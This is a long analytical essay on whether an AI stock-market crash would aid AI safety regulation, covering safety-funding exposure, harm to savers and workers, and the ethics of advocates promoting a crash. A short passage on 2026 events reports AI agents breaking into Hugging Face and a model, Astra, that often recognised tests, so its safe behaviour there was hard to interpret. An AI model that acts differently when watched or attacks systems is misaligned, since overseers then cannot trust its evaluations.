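Even a large company's weakness can be brief. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia fell 47.5 per cent between 6 October and 20 November. By 1 December it had recovered to about 34 per cent below its record, according to *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (The Business Times, 2026). A campaign that needs months to pass a law needs the companies to stay weak for that long, so the three-month condition in Ellen's forecast matters.

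### Idle chips and government money

Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, raised the objection that Ellen found hardest to answer. He argued that an AI company can quickly cut its spending on training and research. The data centres that serve users cost much more and need years of use to pay for themselves, so a slowdown mostly hurts the cloud companies that own them. Those companies then have more computing capacity than they can sell, so its price falls. AI developers lose funding but pay less for computing, their largest expense, and the two effects might cancel out.

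Ellen called this a solid point that he had forgotten. He added that the chips would last for at least three more years, and that researchers freed from the pressure to release products would have time to invent methods that might need less computing and data than today's. If he is right, a crash could help somebody find the successor to large language models.

Nesov's argument is weaker for Anthropic now than it was in 2025. A company gains from falling prices only if it is free to pay them, and Anthropic is bound by its $895 billion of commitments. If prices halved, a new competitor would pay the lower price while Anthropic still owed the old one. Its suppliers might renegotiate, since a bankrupt customer couldn't pay them, but Anthropic would be negotiating from a weak position.

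A crash would probably slow research somewhat, but estimates of how much are rough. Todd expected a modest delay and said that a 50 per cent fall in AI shares might lead him to expect transformative AI a couple of years later. A LessWrong commenter described a cycle in which disappointing models drive investors away, companies cut costs and the next models disappoint too. Cuts would fall heavily on research, since Anthropic uses only about a quarter of its computing to serve paying customers. Cheap chips would offset some of the loss, at least for companies that still had cash.

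Governments could also replace the money AI companies would lose in a crash. Ellen became less confident of a crash after the 2024 US election, because the incoming administration's ties to technology investors made him think it would back the AI race whether or not anyone needed the products. He has also suggested that international tension and civil unrest could lead states to buy more autonomous weapons and automated surveillance, which would give AI companies new customers as ordinary ones left. Either kind of support would be bad for his plan, since a government that depends on AI companies for weapons, or has put public money into them, has a stake in their success.

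A rescue can also give a government power over a company. When the United States rescued General Motors in 2009, it forced out the company's chief executive. A government rescuing an AI developer could make its help conditional on safety tests or a halt to certain training. Officials would have to want those conditions and know which ones to ask for.

### Which laws a crash would produce

Crashes have led to binding laws before. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 followed the dotcom bust and the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 followed the banking crisis. Both support Ellen's belief that legislators will act against a disgraced industry. But the first dealt mainly with company accounts and auditors, not with what the internet might do to its users, and the second dealt mainly with banks and financial markets. After an AI crash, legislators might likewise write rules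 on circular deals and hidden debt. The US Securities and Exchange Commission is already investigating Nvidia's accounting, according to Reuters reporting cited by Bomey.

Ellen's coalition would try to widen the agenda, but the laws on his list differ in how much they would reduce catastrophic risk. Product liability mostly applies after a company has released something. Much of the danger that advocates fear comes earlier, when a company trains a model or uses it in its own research. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, reports OpenAI's claim that its agents now do about three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. A company could stop selling a model and keep using it this way. A ban on scraping would restrict training, but less so for companies that have already collected their data.

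Limits on computing power would restrict training directly, and they would matter more if a crash made chips cheap. But developers can respond by training models more efficiently, which 80,000 Hours compares to engineers building a more efficient engine when a car's fuel is limited. DeepSeek appeared to do this in early 2025 with a model that rivalled the best American ones and reportedly used a fraction of the computing power.

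Compute limits would also be hard to explain to a public that had just concluded the technology was a failure. Environmentalists might support them anyway, because large training runs use a lot of electricity. But they would probably want a limit on total energy use, which a company could meet by serving fewer customers while it trained a more dangerous model. To prevent this, someone would have to write a limit on training into the bill before the coalition agreed on a simpler energy limit.

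### What a crash would do to safety groups' money

A crash would cut the income of many of the organisations that Ellen wants to see act. As Todd explained in 2024, much of the money for AI safety comes from donors whose wealth rises and falls with AI shares. Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, appeared to hold shares in Meta, and other donors owned part of Anthropic. AI shares would probably fall together with other shares and cryptocurrencies, so donors' capital might halve. Todd expected less damage than in 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's main backers. But he thought that cancelled projects would hurt morale, leading to disputes inside the movement that would attract hostile press.

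Some AI safety donors hold AI shares on purpose, a strategy called mission hedging. Mission hedgers own assets that gain value when the problem they care about gets worse, so they have the most to give when it is most urgent. If AI shares fall because progress has stalled, these donors have less to give, but the danger is also further away. The hedge fails if shares fall because of debt or interest rates while the models keep improving, since safety groups then lose funding with no drop in risk.

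The sums are now far larger than when Todd wrote. Moskovitz and Tuna's main grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now seeks other rich donors too, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety. The couple moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit last year to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The money available for grants still depends on Anthropic's share price.

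Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83. The company has also put about 850 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund for research and other work to spread the benefits of AI. Anthropic matches employees' own pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. TechCrunch estimates that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match could add about $53 billion, at a share price of around $95, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* (2026). TechCrunch's interviews suggested that most of the employees' money would go to effective altruist and AI safety organisations.

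The table scales these estimates to other share prices, in billions of dollars.

| Share price | Founders' pledge | Public Benefit Fund | Employee pledges and company match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110.76 (close on 1 December) | 149 | 94 | 89 |
| $83 (offering price) | 112 | 71 | 66 |
| $73.85 (low on 25 November) | 100 | 63 | 59 |
| $41.50 (half the offering price) | 56 | 35 | 33 |

A crash would now threaten a future windfall for AI safety more than existing budgets. The founders' pledge gained about $50 billion in the six days between the November low and 1 December. Even at half the offering price, employee pledges and the match would be worth about four times everything Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. If only a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would still receive more than $3 billion.

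The windfall is far from certain, however. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, so a crash this winter would reduce the value of those shares before they could give them away. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the company's share filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. After a crash, employees who had expected to be millionaires might also decide to keep what was left.

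Organisations that expand before the money arrives are the most exposed to a crash. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, a discussion from December 2025, donors were already planning around the expected money, for example by training researchers or starting groups that could absorb it. If the money does not arrive, the new groups will compete with the old ones for a smaller pool. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press in the KSL report that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Gifts from many Anthropic employees would look like support from many funders, but they would all depend on the same share price.

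Researchers and policy insiders, who often depend on large grants, would lose more funding in a crash than protest groups that rely on small donations. Some people in effective altruism already expect Anthropic money to favour technical research over activism against AI companies. A crash might therefore shift influence within the movement towards the activists whom Ellen wants to fund, while leaving less money to fund them. It would also weaken the conflict of interest described by critics of mission hedging, who say that donors with AI shares have a financial reason to oppose a pause. Todd, who put about half of his own share investments into AI companies, said he was worried about this too.

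### Growth as a reason not to regulate

A government that depends on AI investment for growth has a reason to avoid rules that would slow that investment. The United States does depend on it. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) says that AI investment helped the economy grow at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the most recent quarter. Some parts of the country have courted data centres because building them creates jobs, and many Americans hold AI shares through their pension funds.

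Slowing the most advanced development would affect this growth more than it might seem, because the current boost comes largely from construction, and companies are building because they expect to need far more computing for future models. 80,000 Hours points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use today's ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Businesses would also keep any gains from using AI. A legislator can therefore believe that existing AI is useful, worry about the next generation, and still fear the economic effect of a pause.

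The evidence that this fear has held governments back is weaker. The cuts to safety institutes that Ellen listed in 2025 happened during the boom, which fits the theory, but rivalry with China, lobbying by AI companies or a general dislike of regulation could also explain them.

The events of this autumn count against the theory, at least in its strong form. Democrats won both chambers of Congress after promising tougher rules for AI and a slower build-out of data centres, and voters overwhelmingly backed data-centre moratoriums. Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, won the governorship of Texas, a state central to the build-out. The US government has also imposed new export controls on chips, which have reduced Nvidia's sales. None of this proves that Congress will restrict AI companies at home, because export controls are meant to protect national security and Democrats may not turn their promises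 into law. But voters chose candidates who threatened to slow AI investment despite the growth it brings, perhaps because people notice a data centre near their home more than a figure for national growth.

A crash could weaken or strengthen this obstacle. Regulation can't scare away investment that has already gone, so AI companies would lose their best economic argument. But a government facing a recession usually wants investment back quickly, and company lobbyists could present any new rule as more harm to a struggling industry. The outcome would probably depend on whom the public blamed for the crash. Ellen's plan would have a chance if voters blamed reckless companies, but the companies would gain sympathy if voters blamed the politicians who had promised regulation.

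### The political window of 2026

An opportunity for political action on AI safety arose in 2026, before any crash. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and calls for slower development followed, including the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to 80,000 Hours, two thirds of Americans across the political spectrum now think AI is moving too fast, and politicians in both parties are alarmed. AI companies say they want to slow down but fear losing customers, investors and researchers to rivals that don't.

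This is much closer to the warning shot Ellen distrusted than to the crash he preferred. Some of his objections have held up. Nobody could have planned for the date, and the incident showed the models could already do serious damage. The industry kept its financial backing, and Anthropic raised a record sum four months later. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was so good at hacking. It then released Astra even though, according to 80,000 Hours, outside testers had said they could not tell whether it was safe. Astra could often recognise a test, which made its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret.

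On the other hand, the warning did not require mass deaths, and it came while people still believed that AI was powerful. The proposals now under discussion are therefore closer to what safety advocates want than most of Ellen's list. One is a system of checkpoints, which would require a company whose model reaches a dangerous level of ability to prove that it can control the model before making it stronger. Another is a cap on the computing used to train a single model, which regulators would raise slowly. Critics say checkpoints come too late, because by then the model exists and somebody could steal it. Both proposals depend on the public believing that AI systems may become dangerous, and Ellen himself expects a crash to destroy that belief.

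Ellen expected a crash to weaken the companies and so make regulation possible. In 2026, however, alarm about AI came first, and AI shares fell partly in reaction to it. They would have fallen to some extent even if nobody had promoted the bubble narrative.

A full crash this winter would come as the new Congress takes office in January. It might leave AI companies less able to fight bills that members have already promised to pass. It might just as easily shift attention from dangerous models to bad loans, with hearings on lost savings and failed lenders filling the calendar. The second outcome is more likely if the bills are still unwritten when prices fall, because legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever draft is ready.

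## Who would be hurt if the AI boom crashed?

A crash would reduce the savings of many people who never chose to buy AI shares. They own them through index funds, which hold every company in a share index in proportion to its market value, or through pension schemes that buy such funds for them. A crash would also hurt people with no savings, because it would eliminate jobs and make borrowing more expensive.

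### Savers and pensions

AI-related companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, up from about a quarter in 2022, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). The Bank identifies AI companies from the holdings of AI-themed investment funds, so its list probably includes some that earn most of their money from other things. The ten largest companies account for about 40 per cent of the index, compared with 29 per cent at the peak of the dotcom bubble, according to Ned Davis Research figures in Hindustan Times' *AI stock sell-off puts US retirement savings at risk*. Buying several funds may not spread the risk, since an S&P 500 fund, a Nasdaq fund and a fund of large growing companies may all hold Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia.

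Many American workers save in a 401(k), a retirement account arranged through their employer. *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that roughly two-thirds of 401(k) savers at Fidelity, a large provider, keep all their 401(k) money in a target-date fund. These funds hold mostly shares for young workers and move into bonds as retirement approaches, which partly protects the people with the least time to recover from a crash.

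Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a saver has $200,000, with 60 per cent in a US index fund and the rest in cash and bonds that keep their value. Half of the $120,000 in the fund is in AI shares, which fall by 50 per cent. The other half falls by 15 per cent. The loss is

$60,000 × 0.50 + $60,000 × 0.15 = $30,000 + $9,000 = $39,000

or 19.5 per cent of the saver's money. Getting back to $200,000 would take a gain of about 24 per cent on what is left.

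The fund in this example falls 32.5 per cent. The Bank of England has modelled a 45 per cent fall in US shares, which would cost the same saver $54,000, or 27 per cent. If AI shares only halved, other shares would have to fall 40 per cent on average for the index to fall that far. The Bank's scenario therefore implies either a much deeper fall in AI shares or a panic that spreads well beyond them.

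A saver aged 35 can wait for prices to recover and buy more shares cheaply in the meantime, but someone who has just retired may have to sell while prices are low. Financial planners call this sequence-of-returns risk. If our saver withdraws $10,000 a year from the reduced $161,000, and prices stay down for three years and then recover fully, about $162,700 remains. Without the crash, $170,000 would remain, ignoring any other growth. Retirees can avoid this risk if they have enough cash and bonds to live on until shares recover, so those who retire with little besides shares are most at risk.

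The losses so far are much smaller than in these examples. On 20 November the S&P 500 closed 11.6 per cent below its record, but it ended the month up 7.3 per cent for the year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Wall Street Struggles in November Amidst Cooling Artificial Intelligence*.

British savers own the same companies. Jason Hollands of the investment platform Bestinvest, quoted in Head Topics' *Nasdaq Crashes 10%*, estimates that a typical UK pension has about 70 per cent of its money in shares, and about two-thirds of that in US companies. By this rule of thumb, US shares make up about 47 per cent of the pension, so a 45 per cent fall in them would cut its value by about 21 per cent. The Bank's scenario also includes a weaker dollar. If the dollar fell by 10 per cent as well, a fund with no protection against currency changes would lose about 24 per cent. These losses would matter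 most for people whose pension is a pot of investments, because employers bear most of the risk in defined-benefit pensions, which promise a set income.

In June, Nest, the largest UK workplace pension scheme, had about 11 per cent of its £68.4 billion in the shares and bonds of eleven chipmakers and data-centre operators, according to Portfolio.hu's *Kimondta a felügyelet* (2026), a Hungarian report.

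On 22 October The Pensions Regulator, which oversees UK workplace schemes, published guidance asking trustees to look for AI exposure they might not know about (Professional Pensions, *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure*, 2026). The regulator wants trustees to add up direct and indirect exposure across the whole portfolio and test it against a "severe but plausible" downturn (Actuarial Post, *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios*). Trustees should also check whether their investments would still balance one another in a downturn, when assets that normally move separately can fall together. For example, a scheme might find that its power company shares, its property fund and its fund that lends to private businesses all depend on data centres.

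Arab48's *بريطانيا تطالب بفحص محافظ التقاعد الاستثمارية* (2026) reports that the regulator named disappointing adoption, tighter regulation and overbuilding as possible causes of a fall. The regulator presented these as risks to test rather than forecasts, and did not tell trustees to sell. *UK Pensions* (2026), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, says the regulator also wants schemes whose members bear the investment risk to plan how to contact them quickly in a downturn, so that fewer members make bad decisions.

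Small pension schemes may struggle to manage the risk of a crash. Portfolio.hu cites a survey in which only a quarter of schemes with fewer than 100 members had a formal risk management system, compared with about 90 per cent of large ones. Caution has also hurt fund managers' careers. Several have complained to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that pension schemes dropped them for holding too little US technology. The Swedish report *Fick sparken för att de undvek AI-hajpen*, from Dagens PS, points out that cautious managers also lost mandates before the crash of 2000.

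### Workers

Building a data centre takes many more people than running one. A 2017 study by the US Chamber of Commerce estimated that a typical large data centre employed 1,688 local workers during construction and 157 afterwards. Many of today's sites are far bigger, but the imbalance remains. If a company cancelled a planned site, electricians and builders would lose work almost at once. A finished site could keep its small staff as long as somebody wanted to run it.

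Suppliers would be hurt next, because they depend on the hyperscalers' spending. According to the Bank of England, analysts' forecast for the hyperscalers' 2028 investment rose from less than $600 billion in December 2025 to more than $1 trillion by July 2026. Suppliers that hire and expand to meet the higher forecast would have the most to cut. Many of their workers live in Taiwan and South Korea, where AI companies also make up a large share of the stock market.

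Losing a job in a recession costs more than the wages missed while looking for another. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter's *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011) studied American men who lost established jobs in mass layoffs. Over the rest of their careers, the men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 per cent. For a worker on $70,000, 2.8 years of earnings is nearly $200,000, five times the loss of the saver above.

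The autumn sell-off had not yet reached the job market. Figures from the payroll company ADP, reported in NDTV Profit's *S&P 500 Muted As Nvidia's Huang Triggers Rotation Out Of Tech*, suggest that US companies added jobs faster in November than in October. Skilled electricians might find other work if only data-centre building slowed, but they would be much worse off if the whole economy slowed too.

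### Credit and spending

People who own no shares and whose jobs don't depend on data centres would feel a crash mainly through credit. The Bank of England's scenario starts in the United States, when investors lower their expectations for AI's productivity and profits. US shares fall by 45 per cent over six quarters, the dollar weakens for a long period, and spreads on corporate debt widen by 350 basis points. UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. That is around £65 billion on annual output of about £3 trillion, or more than £2,000 per household.

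Falling share prices cause about 36 per cent of the damage, or 0.8 points, and wider credit spreads cause about half, or 1.1 points. Frightened lenders charge all companies more, so a British furniture maker with no connection to AI pays more for its loans and puts off hiring.

The Bank expects UK banks to cope, because they have already passed stress tests that covered an economic shock of this size. But it has left effects through the labour market to later work, and its conclusion depends on the US and UK government bond markets continuing to work. The Bank said the consequences could be more significant if those markets came under pressure.

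Some of the lending to AI companies comes from private credit funds, which make loans outside the banking system. The Bank cites an OECD estimate that "the share of private credit financing AI investment" rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025. Pension schemes and insurers supply much of this money, so a worker's pension could lose on AI shares and AI loans at the same time. Savers who put money into private credit directly might be unable to get it out. By July several funds open to ordinary investors were facing heavy withdrawal requests, and some had limited withdrawals.

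Households that feel poorer also spend less. Gita Gopinath, formerly second-in-command at the IMF, estimated in *The Economist* in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dotcom bust would wipe out more than $20 trillion of American household wealth. She expected it to cut consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points, taking about two points off GDP growth before counting any fall in investment. Prices have moved since then, but a crash would still hurt the economy in the same way. The richest tenth of US households own nearly nine-tenths of household-held shares, by the Federal Reserve's estimates, so they would lose the most money, but the waiters, shop assistants and decorators who depend on their spending would lose work.

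### Would it be more like 2000 or 2008?

The last two big American crashes hurt investors by similar amounts but did very different amounts of damage to jobs. The figures below come from US market and labour statistics, except those in the last row, which show how each market fall would have affected the same hypothetical saver.

| | Crash of 2000–02 | Crash of 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 | 49% | 57% |
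| US payroll jobs lost | 2.7 million (about 2%) | 8.7 million (about 6%) |
| Peak unemployment rate | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Time for employment to regain its peak | about 4 years | over 6 years |
| Loss on $200,000 with 60% in an S&P 500 fund | $58,800 | $68,400 |

Pension losses are harder to compare because the damage after 2000 appeared more slowly than in 2008. Private pension funds in OECD countries lost about 23 per cent of their value in 2008. After 2000, the losses emerged as companies failed and left pension promises they could not pay. The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, which insures company pensions in the United States, went from a surplus of $9.7 billion in 2000 to a deficit of $23.3 billion in 2004. Some workers lost their jobs and savings together. Enron's employees had more than half of their 401(k) money in Enron shares when the company collapsed. Staff at AI companies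 who hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares face the same risk.

The argument that a crash would resemble the one in 2000 is that this is mainly a boom in shares, whereas in 2008 the losses fell on homes bought with borrowed money and on the banks that had lent it. UK household debt is now low by historical standards, and AI companies' outstanding debt was still fairly small at the start of 2026. The leading companies are also in better shape than the dotcom firms were. Hank Smith of the investment firm Haverford Trust told NHPR that he does not expect companies like Meta and Apple to go out of business. By this reasoning, a crash would hurt technology regions and recent investors but be fairly mild elsewhere. The local damage could still be severe. After 2000, the San Jose area, the centre of Silicon Valley, lost about a sixth of its jobs.

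People who expect something closer to 2008 point to how quickly the debt is growing and how much of it is hard to see. The Bank of England is particularly worried that several weak points could fail together, including hedge fund borrowing, private credit and government debt. Governments owe more than they did in either earlier crash, so they would have less room to help. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates sharply in 2001 and 2008, but it raised them this September and investors expect another rise this month. If inflation kept it from cutting rates, even the milder kind of AI crash could do more damage than the dotcom crash did.

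An AI crash this winter would probably be closer to the dot-com crash of 2000 than to the financial crisis of 2008, because banks look sound and most of the losses would fall on shareholders. But more borrowing would make a crash in 2028 look more like 2008.

### Predicting a crash, hoping for one and causing one

Predicting a crash, wanting one, and acting to bring one about are separate things, and each raises its own moral questions.

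*‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the BBC in October that there could be "some correction of asset prices at some point". Someone can predict a crash without wishing harm on pensioners, and the prediction can protect people, for example by prompting a saver close to retirement to check how much of a fund is in shares. Like any good forecaster, an advocate who predicts a crash should give honest odds and disclose any bet on the outcome.

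Savers can lose money even by acting on a sound warning. In December 1996 Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked publicly whether "irrational exuberance" had inflated share prices. The S&P 500 was higher at the bottom of the dotcom crash in 2002 than on the day he spoke, so anyone who sold on his warning and waited for the bottom would have bought back at a higher price. Advocates who think AI is a bubble should therefore avoid sounding as if they are giving investment advice.

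Hoping for a crash harms nobody directly. Ellen hopes for one because he thinks it would make new laws possible, and he wants some of them to protect workers. But anyone who wants a crash is likely to overestimate its chances and underestimate the harm it would do. An advocate who would welcome the political results should be at least as ready to campaign for unemployment pay and pension protection as for limits on computing power.

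Trying to cause a crash is harder to defend, because it makes other people's losses part of the plan. Many philosophers accept some version of the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming people as a means to a good end is harder to justify than harming them as a side effect. A legal cap on the computing used in training might push AI shares down, but it would restrict training just as well if they rose. A provoked crash works only if investors lose money, because those losses make them stop funding the companies.

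When savers own AI companies through their pensions, the same fall in share price that cuts off a company's funding also shrinks those pensions. An advocate therefore has a weak defence in saying that the target is the companies' funding and that savers' losses are an unwanted side effect.

### Does preventing a catastrophe outweigh the losses?

Double effect will not persuade people who judge actions only by their results, since a saver who loses $39,000 is equally poor whether or not anyone intended the loss. These people can argue that a catastrophe would be so much worse than the lost savings and jobs of a recession that almost any reduction in its probability would justify that harm. If an AI catastrophe could kill all 8 billion people alive, cutting its probability by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average.

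The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the assumption that a crash would reduce the risk. A crash could also make chips cheaper, pass powerful models to less careful owners and persuade the public that there is nothing to regulate. Suppose that a crash is 55 per cent likely to lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point and 45 per cent likely to raise it by the same amount. The expected reduction is a hundredth of a point, or 800,000 lives saved. If the odds are reversed, the expected result is 800,000 deaths. Nobody can estimate the political effects of a crash accurately enough to know whether it is more likely to lower the risk or raise it, but it would almost certainly harm workers and savers.

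A committed consequentialist would say that people must still act on their best guess. But even if that guess favours a crash, encouraging one has to be better than the alternatives. The same effort could go into campaigning for a training cap or safety tests, which aim directly at the danger and do not need anyone to lose a pension. The catastrophe argument is a good reason to accept economic losses that come with an effective law, but a much weaker reason to seek losses in the hope that such a law will follow.

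### People who never agreed to it

Savers accept the risk that markets will fall, but a worker whose employer chose the default pension fund has not agreed to let campaigners push the market down. An electrician who loses a contract in a crash never even accepted that risk, and has no share of the boom's profits to fall back on.

Advocates can answer that AI companies already impose a risk of death on everybody without their consent. That is a serious complaint against the companies, but it does not justify harming third parties, just as a factory's pollution does not entitle its neighbours to burn down the workers' houses.

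A better answer is that the people harmed might agree if someone explained the choice to them. US government agencies value safety measures at around $13 million per death prevented, based largely on how much people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks. By that measure, our saver should accept a $39,000 loss in return for cutting their chance of dying by 0.3 percentage points. Many people who fear AI would think that a bargain. But the $13 million figure is an average, and losing $39,000 would hurt a retired cleaner much more than an engineer. The calculation also assumes that the crash would reduce the risk, which nobody can promise.

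Legislation is fairer in this respect because voters can reject the politicians who propose a law, and legislators can phase it in and compensate the people it hurts. These protections are incomplete, since British pensioners and Taiwanese chip workers can't vote in congressional elections, but people hurt by a crash would have neither.

### Is an early fall kinder than a late one?

Some people who would welcome a fall in AI shares say that one is coming anyway, and that a smaller fall now would hurt less than a larger one later. There is some support for this. If AI shares still made up only a quarter of the index, as in 2022, the falls in the first example would have cost our saver $28,500 instead of $39,000. Each year of the boom also adds debt that could go bad and workers whose jobs depend on continued building.

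The argument assumes that a later crash is inevitable, but AI revenue could still catch up with prices. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) accepted that AI's economic effects might justify high share prices. NDTV Profit reports that JPMorgan's strategists are optimistic about shares in 2027, while those at the broker Kepler expect technology shares to end the year lower. If the optimists are right, an early crash would destroy jobs and savings without preventing a later one.

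Nobody can choose the size of a crash. A small fall can spread once borrowers have to sell, or it can reverse within weeks and leave the boom intact. A fall mild enough to spare savers would probably leave the largest AI companies able to raise money, as Anthropic did in November. Advocates who want a crash to stop AI development therefore need one big enough to do serious harm, and they cannot defend it as the gentle option.

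The concern about a late crash is still a good reason to support the IMF's recommended limits on borrowing by AI companies and their investors. These limits would slow the debt-funded part of the build-out and reduce the losses whenever a crash came.

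## Could advocates' words bring on or hasten a crash?

The moral objections to provoking a crash matter in practice only if advocates could provoke one. Talk of a bubble would slow AI development only if it led people to sell their shares or refuse to lend, prices stayed low, and AI companies cut research for lack of money. Anthropic has far more cash than its purchases and leases will cost over the next twelve months, so a bad month on the stock market would not interrupt its training runs. OpenAI is still looking for investors and CoreWeave faces very high borrowing costs, so a fall too short to hurt Anthropic could still hurt them.

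### How a story could move money

The economist Robert Shiller (2017), in *Narrative Economics*, compares popular stories to infectious diseases. He defines a narrative as a simple story or explanation, true or not, that people like to repeat because it stirs feelings or seems to serve their interests. People who keep hearing about a coming slump may put off buying furniture or hiring staff, and the slump that follows gives them more to talk about. In financial markets, a story can influence even people who doubt it, since an investor who expects others to sell has a reason to sell first.

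Shiller borrows a model from epidemiology. It divides the population into people who have not yet caught the story (S), people who are spreading it (I) and people who have lost interest. If c is the rate at which the story passes between people and r the rate at which they tire of it, the number of spreaders changes according to

dI/dt = cSI − rI

The story spreads as long as cS is greater than r, so it fades once too few people are left who haven't heard it.

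A hypothetical example shows how much extra voices add to a story that is already spreading. Suppose ten million people are repeating the bubble story and their number grows by 5 per cent a week. If a campaign recruited another 100,000, the story would reach any larger number of people about a day and a half sooner. A million recruits would bring it forward by about two weeks.

A new version of a story can matter much more than extra people repeating an existing one. Shiller points out that each narrative starts with one person or a few, and that some versions are far more contagious than others. But he thinks predicting which versions will spread is about as hard as predicting which films will succeed. He also concedes that no controlled experiment has shown that stories cause economic fluctuations, and that falling prices may produce gloomy stories rather than result from them.

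### What bad press does to prices

In *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, Paul Tetlock tested whether pessimism in "Abreast of the Market", a daily *Wall Street Journal* column, predicted share prices over the next five trading days. He used a program to count types of words in the column from 1984 to 1999 and turned the counts into a pessimism score. His test allowed for recent returns, trading volume and volatility.

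When pessimism in the column rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, the Dow Jones index fell by an extra 8.1 basis points the next day. It regained 6.8 of them over the following four days, and the remaining 1.3 were statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the column had contained real news about company profits, the loss would have lasted. The effect on small companies' shares was more persistent. Tetlock also found that, as Shiller feared, a fall in the Dow made the next day's column gloomier.

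An effect of 8.1 basis points is tiny. If the Dow fell by that much every trading day and recovered none of the losses, it would take about 855 trading days, more than three years, to halve.

Diego García's *Sentiment during recessions* (2012) used two *New York Times* columns from 1905 to 2005 and found an effect of 12 basis points in recessions and 3.5 in expansions. More than half of the effect disappeared within four days. Lachana and Schröder (2025) found a similarly brief effect for market articles on Seeking Alpha, a website for investors. García's result is the most encouraging for an advocate who wants to amplify talk of a bubble, because it suggests that investors are more sensitive to words when times are already bad.

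Short sellers have a much larger effect. They borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, and activist short sellers publish their case against the company. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* (Appel and Fos, 2023) links these campaigns to abnormal returns of −7 per cent, measured against the returns investors would otherwise expect. In a study of 383 short-seller reports, summarised on Nordot, shares were down 11.2 per cent against the market after three days, 14.5 per cent after two months and 22.6 per cent after six months.

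Some short sellers' campaigns lower prices only briefly. Joshua Mitts (2020), in *Short and Distort*, examined 1,720 pseudonymous attacks between 2010 and 2017 and found that prices fell and then rebounded sharply. He blamed manipulative options trading, though defenders of short sellers say earnings announcements explain the pattern. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Looking Under the Hood of Activist Fraud Campaigns* (2024) reports a rebound within five days in a third of campaigns that alleged fraud, but no systematic difference in long-term performance between those companies and the others.

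Lasting price falls probably depend on information that investors can check. Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied 124 short-selling campaigns and found that investors rushed to read the target's official filings before and while shareholders sold. Short sellers also pick companies that are already in trouble, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. Their targets are also small by AI standards. The average loss in the study of 383 reports was $416 million after three days, which implies a company worth about $3.7 billion, while Anthropic is worth about 380 times as much.

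An advocate who repeats that AI is a bubble is much like the newspaper columnist. An advocate who discovered and revealed that an AI company had hidden a large loan guarantee would be closer to the short seller, and might permanently lower that company's share price.

### What has set off AI sell-offs

Several sudden falls in share prices have followed news or arguments about AI, but the news did not always suggest that AI was weak.

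| Date of fall | News | What it suggested about AI | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 model | Too cheap to need so many chips | Nvidia −17%, or about $590 billion |
| 19 August 2025 | MIT report on failed projects, and Altman's remark about investors | Too weak to justify the prices | Nasdaq −1.5%, Nvidia −3.5% |
| 23 February 2026 | Citrini Research's scenario for 2028 | Too strong for other companies to survive | Dow −1.7% |
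| 14 September 2026 | Amodei's call for a slower pace | Too strong to develop at full speed | Chip index down more than 4% |

DeepSeek had released R1 a week before Nvidia's shares fell. The weekend before the fall, DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US download chart, and many more people heard how cheap the model was. The model had not changed, so the delay fits Shiller's idea of contagion. The shares regained 9 per cent the next day but did not close above their old price until June, partly because of that spring's tariff scare. Nvidia's biggest customers still raised their spending on data centres that year.

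The August 2025 episode is the closest test of the bubble narrative. Hindustan Times' *AI's Big Leaps Are Slowing. That Could Be a Good Thing* (2025) reports that the 95 per cent failure rate in the MIT study applied to pilots of custom AI software, and companies were mostly comfortable with off-the-shelf tools. Many people repeated the number as if it covered all corporate AI, which made a better story. Around the same time Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters at a dinner that investors had become overexcited. The Nasdaq fell only 1.5 per cent that day, even though the story had a famous university and the industry's best-known executive behind it, and Nvidia had regained nearly all its loss a week later. The news may not explain even that fall, because investors were also nervous about a speech by the chairman of the Federal Reserve.

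Borrowing played an important part in the fall in AI shares in July 2026, when lenders forced the hedge fund Situational Awareness to sell. Forced sales can lower prices even if no one changes their mind about the technology.

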